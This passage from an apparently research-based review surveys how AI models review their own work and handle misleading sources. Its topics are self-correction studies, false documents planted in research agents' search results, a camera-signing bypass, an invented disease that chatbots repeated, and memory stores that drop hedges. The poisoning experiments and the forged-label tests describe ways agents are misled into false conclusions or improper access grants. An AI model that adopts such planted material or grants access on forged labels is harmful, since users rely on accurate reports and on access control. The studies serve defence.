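In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models and a group of paid, non-expert annotators the same three tasks. Each participant gave an answer, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to keep it. The tasks were to guess the rating from 1 to 10 that went with a film review, to choose which of four explanations best fitted an answer to a maths question, and to answer questions about the order of events. The table shows results before and after revision for participants who revised their own answers.

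| | Film ratings (mean squared error, lower is better) | Maths explanations (right) | Order of events (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
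| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. Tao and colleagues also had the models answer everything again without seeing their first answers, and ran both versions ten times. On the maths and event questions, seeing the draft usually made no significant difference. Tao and colleagues call this neutral re-generation, because the model might as well have answered a second time from scratch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception on both tasks, doing slightly worse on maths and slightly better on the order of events when it saw its draft. The paper states that no model gained significantly, but its test results show that Claude's gain on the order of events was significant.

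On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when they saw their drafts than when they answered afresh. Tao and colleagues call this distributional flattening. They suggest that the second rating drifts towards the ratings a model gives by default, so it reflects the particular review less than the first rating did.

The prompt caused part of the models' loss of accuracy. Tao and colleagues presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When they instead told the models to revise a rating only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy, but still lost some. The people also had more room to improve on film ratings, since even after revision their average error was larger than that of four of the five models before revision.

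These are older models, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also lost 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points on the maths task.

A reviewer has to find an error and then correct it, and Tao and colleagues tested these abilities separately. On the maths task, models changed their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, without revealing the right ones, the models corrected between 17% and 41% of the wrong answers. Picking at random from the three remaining options would have corrected 33%, and only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better.

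### Errors in the model's own text

One possible obstacle to self-review is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply that begins by giving 3 as the answer. In the published example, the model corrects the user at length but leaves the error in its own reply.

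Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text / accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model that corrects 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. A lack of knowledge does not explain the gap, since the models could fix the same errors when they came from the user.

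Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training examples are polished answers that hardly ever contain a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Training one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples of step-by-step reasoning, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had little or no blind spot. But the planted answers were all wrong, so these tests can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

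The blind spot also matters less for self-critique than the 64.5% figure suggests. The experiment measures whether models correct themselves without being asked for a review, and it uses planted errors, which differ from natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so most natural errors survived even without the blind spot. Tao and colleagues' results fit this, since their models saw their own answers labelled as another annotator's and still did not improve.

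If a model's earlier text interferes with its review, a developer can run the review in a new session that contains only the finished document. Song tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. F1 in the table combines the two percentages before it.

| Type of review | Planted errors found | Objections that matched a planted error | F1 |
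|---|---|---|---|
| New session, document only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, document and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session worked better than a second review in the same session, and this was the only difference that held up across repeated runs. The new session was not clearly better than a single ordinary review. An earlier version of the paper had reported that it was, but Song later excluded one run because its records could not be confirmed as unedited model output. Language may also have affected the results, since reviews were in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the old ones. A new session seems the better place for a second review, but all four types of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

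### Where reviews help

Reviews help most when the model can check an answer against the question. Stav and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which a solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. Checking a solution is easy even when finding one is hard. If one condition is "not A, or C", for example, the solver can see that making A true and C false breaks it. On average, a review without outside information removed 66% of the errors that five models made. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

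On the same paper's multiple-choice questions for experts, the models also gained between 1 and 7 percentage points, but less convincingly. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5%. It changed about three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected a slightly larger number of wrong answers, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with answering a second time, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

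Tie and colleagues found broader gains when they tested several methods on seven sets of questions. On competition mathematics, Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 75% to 82%. Its largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 19% to 41%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing should get 25%. The lower starting accuracy suggests that something else was wrong with the first answers, such as their format, and that the review partly fixed it.

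Reflexion, one of the methods, lowered accuracy on school arithmetic by 19 points without tools and raised it by 3 with them. However, in a sample transcript the model receives confirmation from the software that its answer is correct, so an answer key may have influenced these results. The main results also have no error ranges.

A more informative test in the same paper measured how often two review methods corrected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and how often they spoiled its right ones, using three difficult sets. In the first method, the model writes questions about its own draft and answers them separately. This corrected 41% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. The second method, which searches for evidence, corrected 47% and spoiled 4.5%. By Zhang's formula, the first method improves accuracy if fewer than about 84% of the initial answers are right, and the second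 does so if fewer than about 91% are.

Reasoning models tend to gain less from review. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues count as a reasoning model, scored about the same with review as without it. They suggest that such models already correct themselves before they answer. This agrees with Tsui's finding about reasoning models. The formula also predicts a smaller gain for any strong model, since most of its first answers are right.

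Training can therefore improve self-correction, as training on Tsui's 5,306 examples did, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Tie and colleagues report gains of up to 28 points for models trained to correct themselves. But they compare several models with a single baseline, so some of the difference may have existed before the training.

### Unused information and missing information

Tao and colleagues argue that a review without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. The draft comes from the material the model already had, so it adds no evidence. If X is that material, D the draft and Y the right answer, then

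P(Y | X, D) = P(Y | X)

Someone who had already drawn every conclusion that X allows would learn nothing about Y from reading D, but models often fail to draw them all. In the logic puzzles, the question contains everything needed to find the answer, and a review gives the model another chance to work it out. Tao and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for a model that has not drawn every conclusion its material allows.

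Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in their tasks. Self-review brings large gains and does little damage when the material contains enough information to determine the answer and a wrong answer is easy to recognise. A film review doesn't contain enough information to determine the numerical rating its writer chose, and a model that doesn't know the answer to an expert question can't find it by rereading the question. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how good the first answers were, how strongly the prompt encouraged changes, and whether the experiment revealed which answers were right.

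### When the feedback is correct

Models do not always make full use of outside information, which limits how much it helps them. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had access to the right answer, explained the error without revealing the answer. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the level they would have reached by using all the feedback.

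That level depends on which failures were due to bad feedback. A language model classified the errors that remained. For two versions of Claude 3.7, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to resistance to clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. Overconfidence does not seem to be the cause, since a model's confidence in its first answer did not predict its final accuracy.

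Detailed feedback still helped. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73% of the competition problems when the feedback included explanations, compared with 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

The best recent models follow simple feedback almost perfectly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EXACT FEEDBACK IS NOT CONTROL*, asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a given number of words. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text still failed to meet. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model succeeded in 17.4%. Model size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76% of cases, but Qwen3 32B in only 56%. When models failed, they had often returned to a text they had already tried.

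Adding ten words is much easier than repairing a flawed proof, so these results don't show that the newest models make full use of feedback on hard problems. Feedback from real tools can also be harder to interpret. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model may receive an accurate error message and still misidentify which part of its work caused the error.

### What a review can establish

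A reviewer can find errors that are visible in the material it is given, such as two sentences that contradict each other, a total that doesn't add up, a claim without a citation, or a figure that differs from the one in the supplied page. Many of the faults that audits found in research reports were of this kind, so such a review is worth having.

A review that finds no errors is weaker evidence. In Song's experiment, a single review found little more than a third of the planted contradictions and about a fifth of the planted omissions. On Zhang's reading questions, which test agreement with a supplied text, reviewing made most models less accurate.

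Other errors cannot be detected from the material alone. A model reviewed a draft of Song's own paper in a new session and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that conflicted with the results. It did not notice that 7 of the 15 references had invented co-authors or wrong initials. Only another session that concentrated on the references found those errors. An invented name contradicts nothing else in a paper, so a reviewer has to look it up.

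The outdated benefits page is a similar case, because a reviewer would have received the same text before the limit changed, when $2,000 was right. A reviewer that sees only this text must therefore object equally often before and after the change. Suppose it objects to one in five such answers, and 5% of the answers rest on an outdated page. Then 5% of the answers it objects to are wrong, and so are 5% of those it accepts. Its objections do not help to separate right answers from wrong ones, and neither would those of a far more capable model.

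A good reviewer can still notice that the page has no date and, if it knows that agencies often change such limits, recommend another search or have the draft say that the figure comes from an undated page. That would help the person with an income of $2,200, who might then phone the agency. But the reviewer cannot work out from the old page that the limit has changed, or that it is now $2,400.

With a search tool, the reviewer might find the notice, or it might find only copies of the old page, which add no evidence.

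## Experiments and incidents in which a genuine source is wrong

### What a content credential certifies

A reviewer that searches for more evidence still depends on its sources, and genuine sources can be wrong. A publisher can at least let readers confirm where a file came from by attaching a content credential, a signed record of the file's history. The standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to a C2PA white paper (2025), the record contains the signer's statements about the file, called assertions, such as "created" or "edited". One required assertion ties the record to the file with a code computed from the file's contents, so any later change to the file makes the check fail. A digital signature covers the whole record.

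A valid credential, like any other signature, confirms who signed the file and that it is unchanged, but the signer's assertions may still be dishonest or mistaken. C2PA says in its explainer that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". A trusted time stamp shows that the file existed at a certain moment, but not that its content still applies, so the benefits agency's outdated page could carry a valid credential. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that how far to trust the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

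The recorded history can also have gaps. If someone crops a photo in software that does not support credentials, the record will not mention the crop. The displayed name may belong to whoever exported the file, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*. For text, Young and colleagues note that the standard covers only formats that can hold such records, such as PDF and Office documents. An agent reading ordinary web pages will therefore seldom find a credential to check.

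People can misread credentials too. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people a mock social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. The information often made participants doubt deceptive images, but when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some also stopped believing honest images. The researchers concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content.

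### False documents in a research agent's search results

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what research agents do with a document that looks credible but is wrong. For each of 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, a language model wrote one specific false conclusion and made up 15 institutions, five each of high, medium and low authority. It then wrote four documents for each institution, styled as a research paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post. All 6,000 documents supported the false conclusion for their task.

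One task asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The false conclusion is that a 2024 version of the chemistry program Gaussian has a setting that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of research groups in the field. The supposed publishers of this claim range from an "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" to a forum for Gaussian enthusiasts.

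Five models with web search then checked every document, and the system rewrote any document unless all five judged it misleading. After a manual quality check, 5,933 documents remained. The researchers also checked all 100 false conclusions by hand against authoritative records.

They added the documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent with three different models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. No report adopted it without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did when a single document was available. Two to five documents raised the figure only to between 58% and 61%. A language model judged the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

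The 0% shows that the documents caused the agents to adopt the false conclusions. It does not show that the agents were otherwise accurate, because the conclusions were so specific that no agent was likely to reach one by itself.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table shows how often reports adopted the false conclusion when up to three documents were available. The documents were styled as research papers in the first three rows and had high authority in the last four.

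| Apparent source | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

For the open-source agents, whether a document looked like a research paper mattered more than the standing of its institution. Authority made a much larger difference to Gemini, but the researchers could not alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files alongside its normal web search. An agent may reasonably treat a supplied file as one the user considers relevant, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Gemini also adopted the conclusion twice as often with three documents (54%) as with one (27%), although all three had the same origin and the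 second and third added no evidence.

A signature check would have caught some of these documents, since MIT could not have signed a paper from a centre that does not exist. A forum post signed by the forum itself would still have passed, and the open-source agents adopted almost half of the conclusions from low-authority sources.

When a document appeared mattered most. The open-source agents adopted 40.5% of the false conclusions when the documents were in the first search results and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Further research apparently gives an agent a chance to find better evidence. A document's position within a list of results made almost no difference.

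### How far the defences helped

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it. The other was a second agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected the text.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, range across three models |
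|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction | 37–57% |
| Review of the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but for the weakest model, combining them (62%) worked less well than using either alone. The reviewing agent searched the same collection, including the false documents, so it could find them again and take them as confirmation.

The three models that powered the agents were among the five that had checked the documents beforehand. Each had judged every document misleading when checking was its only task, yet often relied on the same documents while researching. The comparison is not quite fair, because the system had rewritten the documents until all five models rejected them. Still, it suggests that agents should check each source as it comes in, which Zhu and colleagues recommend but did not test.

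The experiment was harder than ordinary research in some ways. The documents were full of the right search terms, and each search preview hinted at the false conclusion. Some conclusions also concerned things that do not exist, such as a made-up Gaussian setting, and few web pages are likely to contradict such claims. An agent that looks for contradicting evidence may therefore find none, and has to treat the lack of any other mention as a warning.

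### Tool results and plain text

In the experiments described earlier, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted wrong answers more readily when a user attributed them to a calculator. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether the slot a message occupies has a similar effect. Claude Opus 5 had to give an item's colour code or abstain. Its only information about the item was a single statement, which was usually wrong.

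In the first study, the model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the statement appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages. In a second study four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 for tool results and 0 of 24 for the model's own messages. The reason the rate for tool results halved is unknown.

The third study suggests that tool results may not carry the special authority that the first two seemed to show. This time the user announced two records in advance, one from the tool and one in plain text, and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did. Plain text was therefore just as persuasive once the user had presented it as part of the task. Bronder concludes that the model responds to the whole way a claim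 is presented to it, and warns that the result covers one model and one artificial task.

Adopting the code was not necessarily a mistake in reasoning, since the model had no evidence against it. Two side results may be more useful to developers. In one version of the first study, the tool result carried extra fields, including one that marked the record as "unchecked". The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the code was right, the model gave it in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. The extra fields reduced right answers without preventing wrong ones, though the samples are small.

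In a separate run, the model could look up the true code with another tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. The lookup was free and always correct, and working agents rarely have such a check.

### Preferences among named sources

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether 12 language models favour certain publishers regardless of content. They gave the models pairs of texts that had the same meaning but carried different publishers' names, and asked which was better. Most of the larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another.

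Some of these preferences are sensible. When the researchers labelled a medical paper as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the models chose it 96% of the time, but they chose a computer vision paper with the same label only 19% of the time. Other preferences are harder to defend. Models treated a publisher's age differently depending on whether the text gave the year it was founded or how many years ago it was founded. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an impersonator could exploit this reliance on how a name looks.

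They also used real articles for each of 3,855 news events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

A model's preference for certain sites can also outweigh the quality of a result. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared pairs of results in which one met the user's requirements slightly less well than the other. Among cases in which the model picked exactly one of the two, it picked the worse result 68% of the time when that result came from a site it preferred and the better one came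 from a site it avoided. It picked the worse result 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

The model was more likely to choose the same result when it carried a preferred site's name, so the name itself had an effect. Song and colleagues reduced the preference by supplying information missing from the results or by prompting the model not to rely on preconceptions about the site. The prompt worked better than the one in the news experiment, perhaps because missing information is easier to correct for than a general view of a newspaper.

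Neither experiment measured whether models believe false statements. But many models clearly give weight to a source's name, which is reasonable when reputable publishers are right more often. The same habit does harm when the reputable source is wrong. For example, an agent that prefers official sites might choose the benefits agency's old page over an advice website that has already reported the new limit.

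### True statements about the wrong year or place

A source can mislead an agent without containing anything false. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions for *MISLEADQA*, such as what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. Each question has three passages. The first correctly answers a slightly different question, such as what the minimum wage was in 2016. The second wrongly gives the 2016 figure for 2015, and the third gives the right answer.

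The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions each model could answer correctly without a passage. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

| Passages supplied | True, but about something else | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage only | 29% | 75% |
| Correct passage, then misleading one | 0.5% | 4% |
| Misleading passage, then correct one | 1.4% | 38% |

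OLMo-2-13B was misled by true passages far more than the other models were, and excluding it lowers the 29% figure to 21%. Adding the correct passage nearly eliminated these errors, which is a good reason for an agent to keep searching. The correct passage helped less against false passages, particularly when the false passage came first.

The benefits agency's old page falls between the two types. Its figure was once true, but without a date it reads as current, so its effect may be closer to that of a false passage. The models in this test had also learned the right answers in training. A model trained before a limit changed would not have learned the new limit, so the error rate could be higher.

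Models often failed to notice that a true passage did not apply. When Wang and colleagues asked them about this separately, the models recognised the mismatch 62% of the time, although every passage named its year, place or subject. When they did recognise it, they still chose the wrong answer 20% of the time.

Telling models to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain cut wrong answers from 29% to 15% when they had only the true but misleading passage. Correct answers fell from 57% to 7%, because the models mostly abstained, as instructed. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 99% to 91% when the models had only the correct passage.

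A milder warning may do less harm when the information is true. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to agents that were not trying to deceive anyone. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while an irrelevant passage usually lowered it by at most 6. In groups of three that decided by vote, one sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the information was true.

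Debate between the agents was less useful. When one of the three had read a false passage, debate was no more accurate than a majority vote among three separate answers. It helped only when most of the agents were misinformed.

### A validly signed photograph that no camera took

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera attach content credentials to photos. According to Nikon's manual, the credentials can record the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that in early September the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to bypass the authentication with the camera's multiple exposure function.

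Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture that an uncertified camera had taken. Within weeks it had also signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate issued so far.

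The picture of the pug had a valid signature from a genuine Nikon certificate, and nobody had altered it after it was signed. But the signature falsely implied that the camera had photographed a real scene. A link to the picture would have worked, and an agent reviewing its own draft would have found the signature valid.

Checking whether the certificate was still valid would have exposed the problem only after Nikon revoked it. PetaPixel reports that even then, the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default, so the pictures still passed. Young and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of conventional offline cameras and recommend storing the signing process in secure hardware.

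Horshack made the picture as a demonstration and wrote on it that a Nikon had signed it. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that relied on the signature would have made the same mistake as the validation tools.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test AI systems. Two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two preprints (papers without peer review) on 26 April and 6 May, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). The preprints' lead author did not exist, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". Several popular chatbots still told people with sore, itchy eyes that they might have the condition, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.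 Smithsonian Magazine names ChatGPT as one of them.

These sources were real but not authenticated. The preprints had permanent identifiers, which show which document a reference means but not who wrote it or whether it is right. While the preprints were online, they would have passed a program that checks whether a link opens. They would also have passed one that checks whether the page contains the claim, since they do describe the disease. Both have since been taken down, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

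Anyone who opened either paper and read the acknowledgements would have known at once. Tracing the sources would also have helped, because both preprints came from the same team. But the newsletter AI Central attributes the chatbots' answers to training data, and an answer from training may have no link to open. Self-review would also have been unlikely to catch the error if the model had learned about the disease this way.

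AI Central reports that a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* later cited the fake preprints, and that the journal retracted it after an inquiry from *Nature*. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the citation to researchers using AI tools to compile references without checking them. Until the retraction, an agent could have found a peer-reviewed paper that seemed to confirm the preprints but relied on them. Reading the cited preprints would have exposed the error at any time, whereas checking for retractions would have worked only after the paper was retracted.

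A widely shared thread about the case introduced another error by claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. According to AI Central, the figure is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day. That estimate is a genuine source, and comparing the claim with it would have revealed the error.

### What experiments and incidents can measure

Experiments measure how often agents accept a false source under conditions the researchers choose. Zhu and colleagues report how often an agent retrieved a false document and, when it did, how often it adopted the document's conclusion. For DeerFlow with its weakest model, these rates were 94% and 81%, so it adopted a false conclusion in 76% of tasks. The retrieval rate was high because the researchers had planted the documents.

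The error rate in ordinary use also depends on how often a convincing false document is available. If such a document is available for one research question in a hundred, and agents adopt its conclusion 54.7% of the time, about one report in 180 will contain such an error. If it is available for one question in ten, about one report in 18 will. None of these experiments measured how often such documents are available, and the frequency probably differs a lot between topics such as chemistry software and celebrity news.

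The incidents show that chatbots used by the public repeat false sources. In Full Fact's test, a Gemini model linked to fake news articles about the royal family. But the incidents don't show how often this happens either, because nobody knows, for example, how many people asked about sore eyes and got a sensible answer.

The known incidents are also unusual because Osmanovic Thunström and Horshack created their fakes on purpose and then told the public about them. When a clerk mistypes a benefits limit on a page, nobody knows about the error, and an agent can repeat it for months before anyone compares the page with the regulation.

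## Experiments on stored claims that have lost their source or their hedge

An agent can also repeat an error for months because the error is in its memory. Memory consolidation can drop who made a claim, when they made it and how sure they were, so the remaining claim looks like an established fact.

### How consolidation works

The documentation of Mem0, a company that makes memory software for agents, gives these steps:

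1. The agent's software sends new messages to Mem0, which looks up related memories.
2. A language model picks out facts, preferences and decisions worth keeping and writes each one as a short statement.
3. The software removes duplicates and stores each statement in a form that it can search by meaning.
4. Before a later reply, the agent's software searches the store and adds the most relevant statements to the model's prompt.

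By default, Mem0 stores these statements instead of the transcript. "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats", which loses nothing important. But if a user writes, "Someone told me on Tuesday that the Leeds office is probably closing in March", and the model in step 2 shortens this to "The Leeds office is closing in March", the statement omits the unnamed source, the day of the conversation and the word "probably". The later steps can't restore these details because they work only with the short statement.

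Developers' instructions may encourage this. LangChain's *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications*, a guide to the memory product LangMem, includes a sample instruction for the model to extract noteworthy facts and indicate their importance. The instruction doesn't mention how certain the facts are.

Products also differ in how they treat older memories. In the version of Mem0 that Chhikara, Khant and colleagues described in *Mem0* (2025), the model compared each new fact with ten similar stored ones. It then added the new fact, used it to extend an existing memory, deleted a memory that the new fact contradicted, or did nothing. The current version only adds memories, according to Mem0's *Add Memory*. A bad update can therefore no longer overwrite a good record, but an outdated fact keeps appearing in searches unless the developer removes it or has set an expiry date.

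### What memory products store

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how Mem0 and LangMem store a casual remark. A user mentioned that a colleague, Alice, was promoted to "admin" last week, although her real clearance was "viewer", the lowest of four levels. In every run, both products stored the promotion as a fact, without indicating that it was only a user's claim. A third store, which kept each message verbatim, never did this.

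This comparison is weaker evidence about hedges than it seems, because the messages printed in the paper contain no hedge, although Kwon calls the remark hedged. One reads "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." The products dropped the attribution to a user. The verbatim store was almost certain to pass, because it automatically adds a "user:" prefix, which Kwon's measure counts as an attribution.

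Two smaller tests used real hedges. In the same paper, Kwon gave Zep, a product that stores facts as links between people and things, claims about twelve people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of 12 cases and with claims attributed to someone in all 12. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, sent ten pieces of hearsay to an unmodified copy of Mem0, which stored eight of them. A program that looks for dropped hedges, sources and dates flagged five of the eight. Mem0 turned one undated rumour that Alice had admin access into a statement that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which removed the doubt and added a false detail. The program also wrongly flagged one of five well-sourced statements.

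How often this problem arises depends on what people tell the agent. Kwon sorted misleading memories by what had gone wrong. Of the 20 from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar qualification. Of the 29 from real business emails, only 2 had, and the other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, an email asking two people whether the logistics department could build a report became the memory "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". Kwon was the only labeller, and a second pass over 40 items matched the first 70% of the time.

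Other researchers have found the same tendency in ordinary rewriting. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim sound more certain as less certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. A language model rated the certainty, and it matched the average human rating better than a typical human rater did.

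Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed memories through repeated consolidation and measured the share that misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or real. With the model Gemma, this share rose from 16% at the first extraction to 78% by the fourth round, and with Qwen from 12% to 93%. In one case, a woman who hoped to found a sports academy was recorded as someone who "is actively building" it. The set of memories also changed between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

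Keeping a source link with each memory helps only if the link is complete. Liu and Zhao examined 400 stored memories and found that the cited passages failed to support 43% of them in one collection and 51% in the other. A search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of the memories with failed citations, much as the audits of research reports found support elsewhere for many badly cited claims.

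A model that reviews stored memories may not detect that a claim has lost its source or hedge. Kwon asked two Claude models whether stored memories would mislead a later reader. Of 20 memories that a human had flagged, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 6 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 10. In their explanations for passing the others, the models wrote that the core fact was accurate.

### How agents act on the wording

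To separate the effect of the source from the effect of the hedge, Kwon bypassed the memory products and put the false claim about Alice directly into an agent's prompt in seven wordings. The agent had to grant each access request, deny it, or escalate it to someone else for a decision. The table shows how often each model granted access that Alice should not have had, out of 72 requests per cell.

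| Wording of the stored claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, attributed ("a user states") | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, with a forged "system of record" label | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
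| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hedged, attributed ("a user thinks") | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figure of 0.81 comes from the mix of requests. In a separate run that covered every clearance level, agents that read a flat claim granted everything an admin may do and refused only what was reserved for the highest level, "owner". The forged label therefore could not raise the rate any further, so the experiment can't show whether an official-sounding source adds trust. Citing a weak source reduced trust only a little. Four of the five models treated "a user states" almost exactly like a bare statement, although any user could have made the claim up.

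This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments in which a publisher's name changed a model's choice, because the model in those experiments had two texts to compare and here it had only one claim.

When Alice really was an admin but the memory flatly listed her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested wrongly refused every request, so they were not simply inclined to grant access. In a second task, an agent approved expenses against a budget figure that was too high. It overspent equally often whether the figure had no source, an attribution or a forged attribution. Hedges worked less well in this task, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen treated "probably" like a flat statement.

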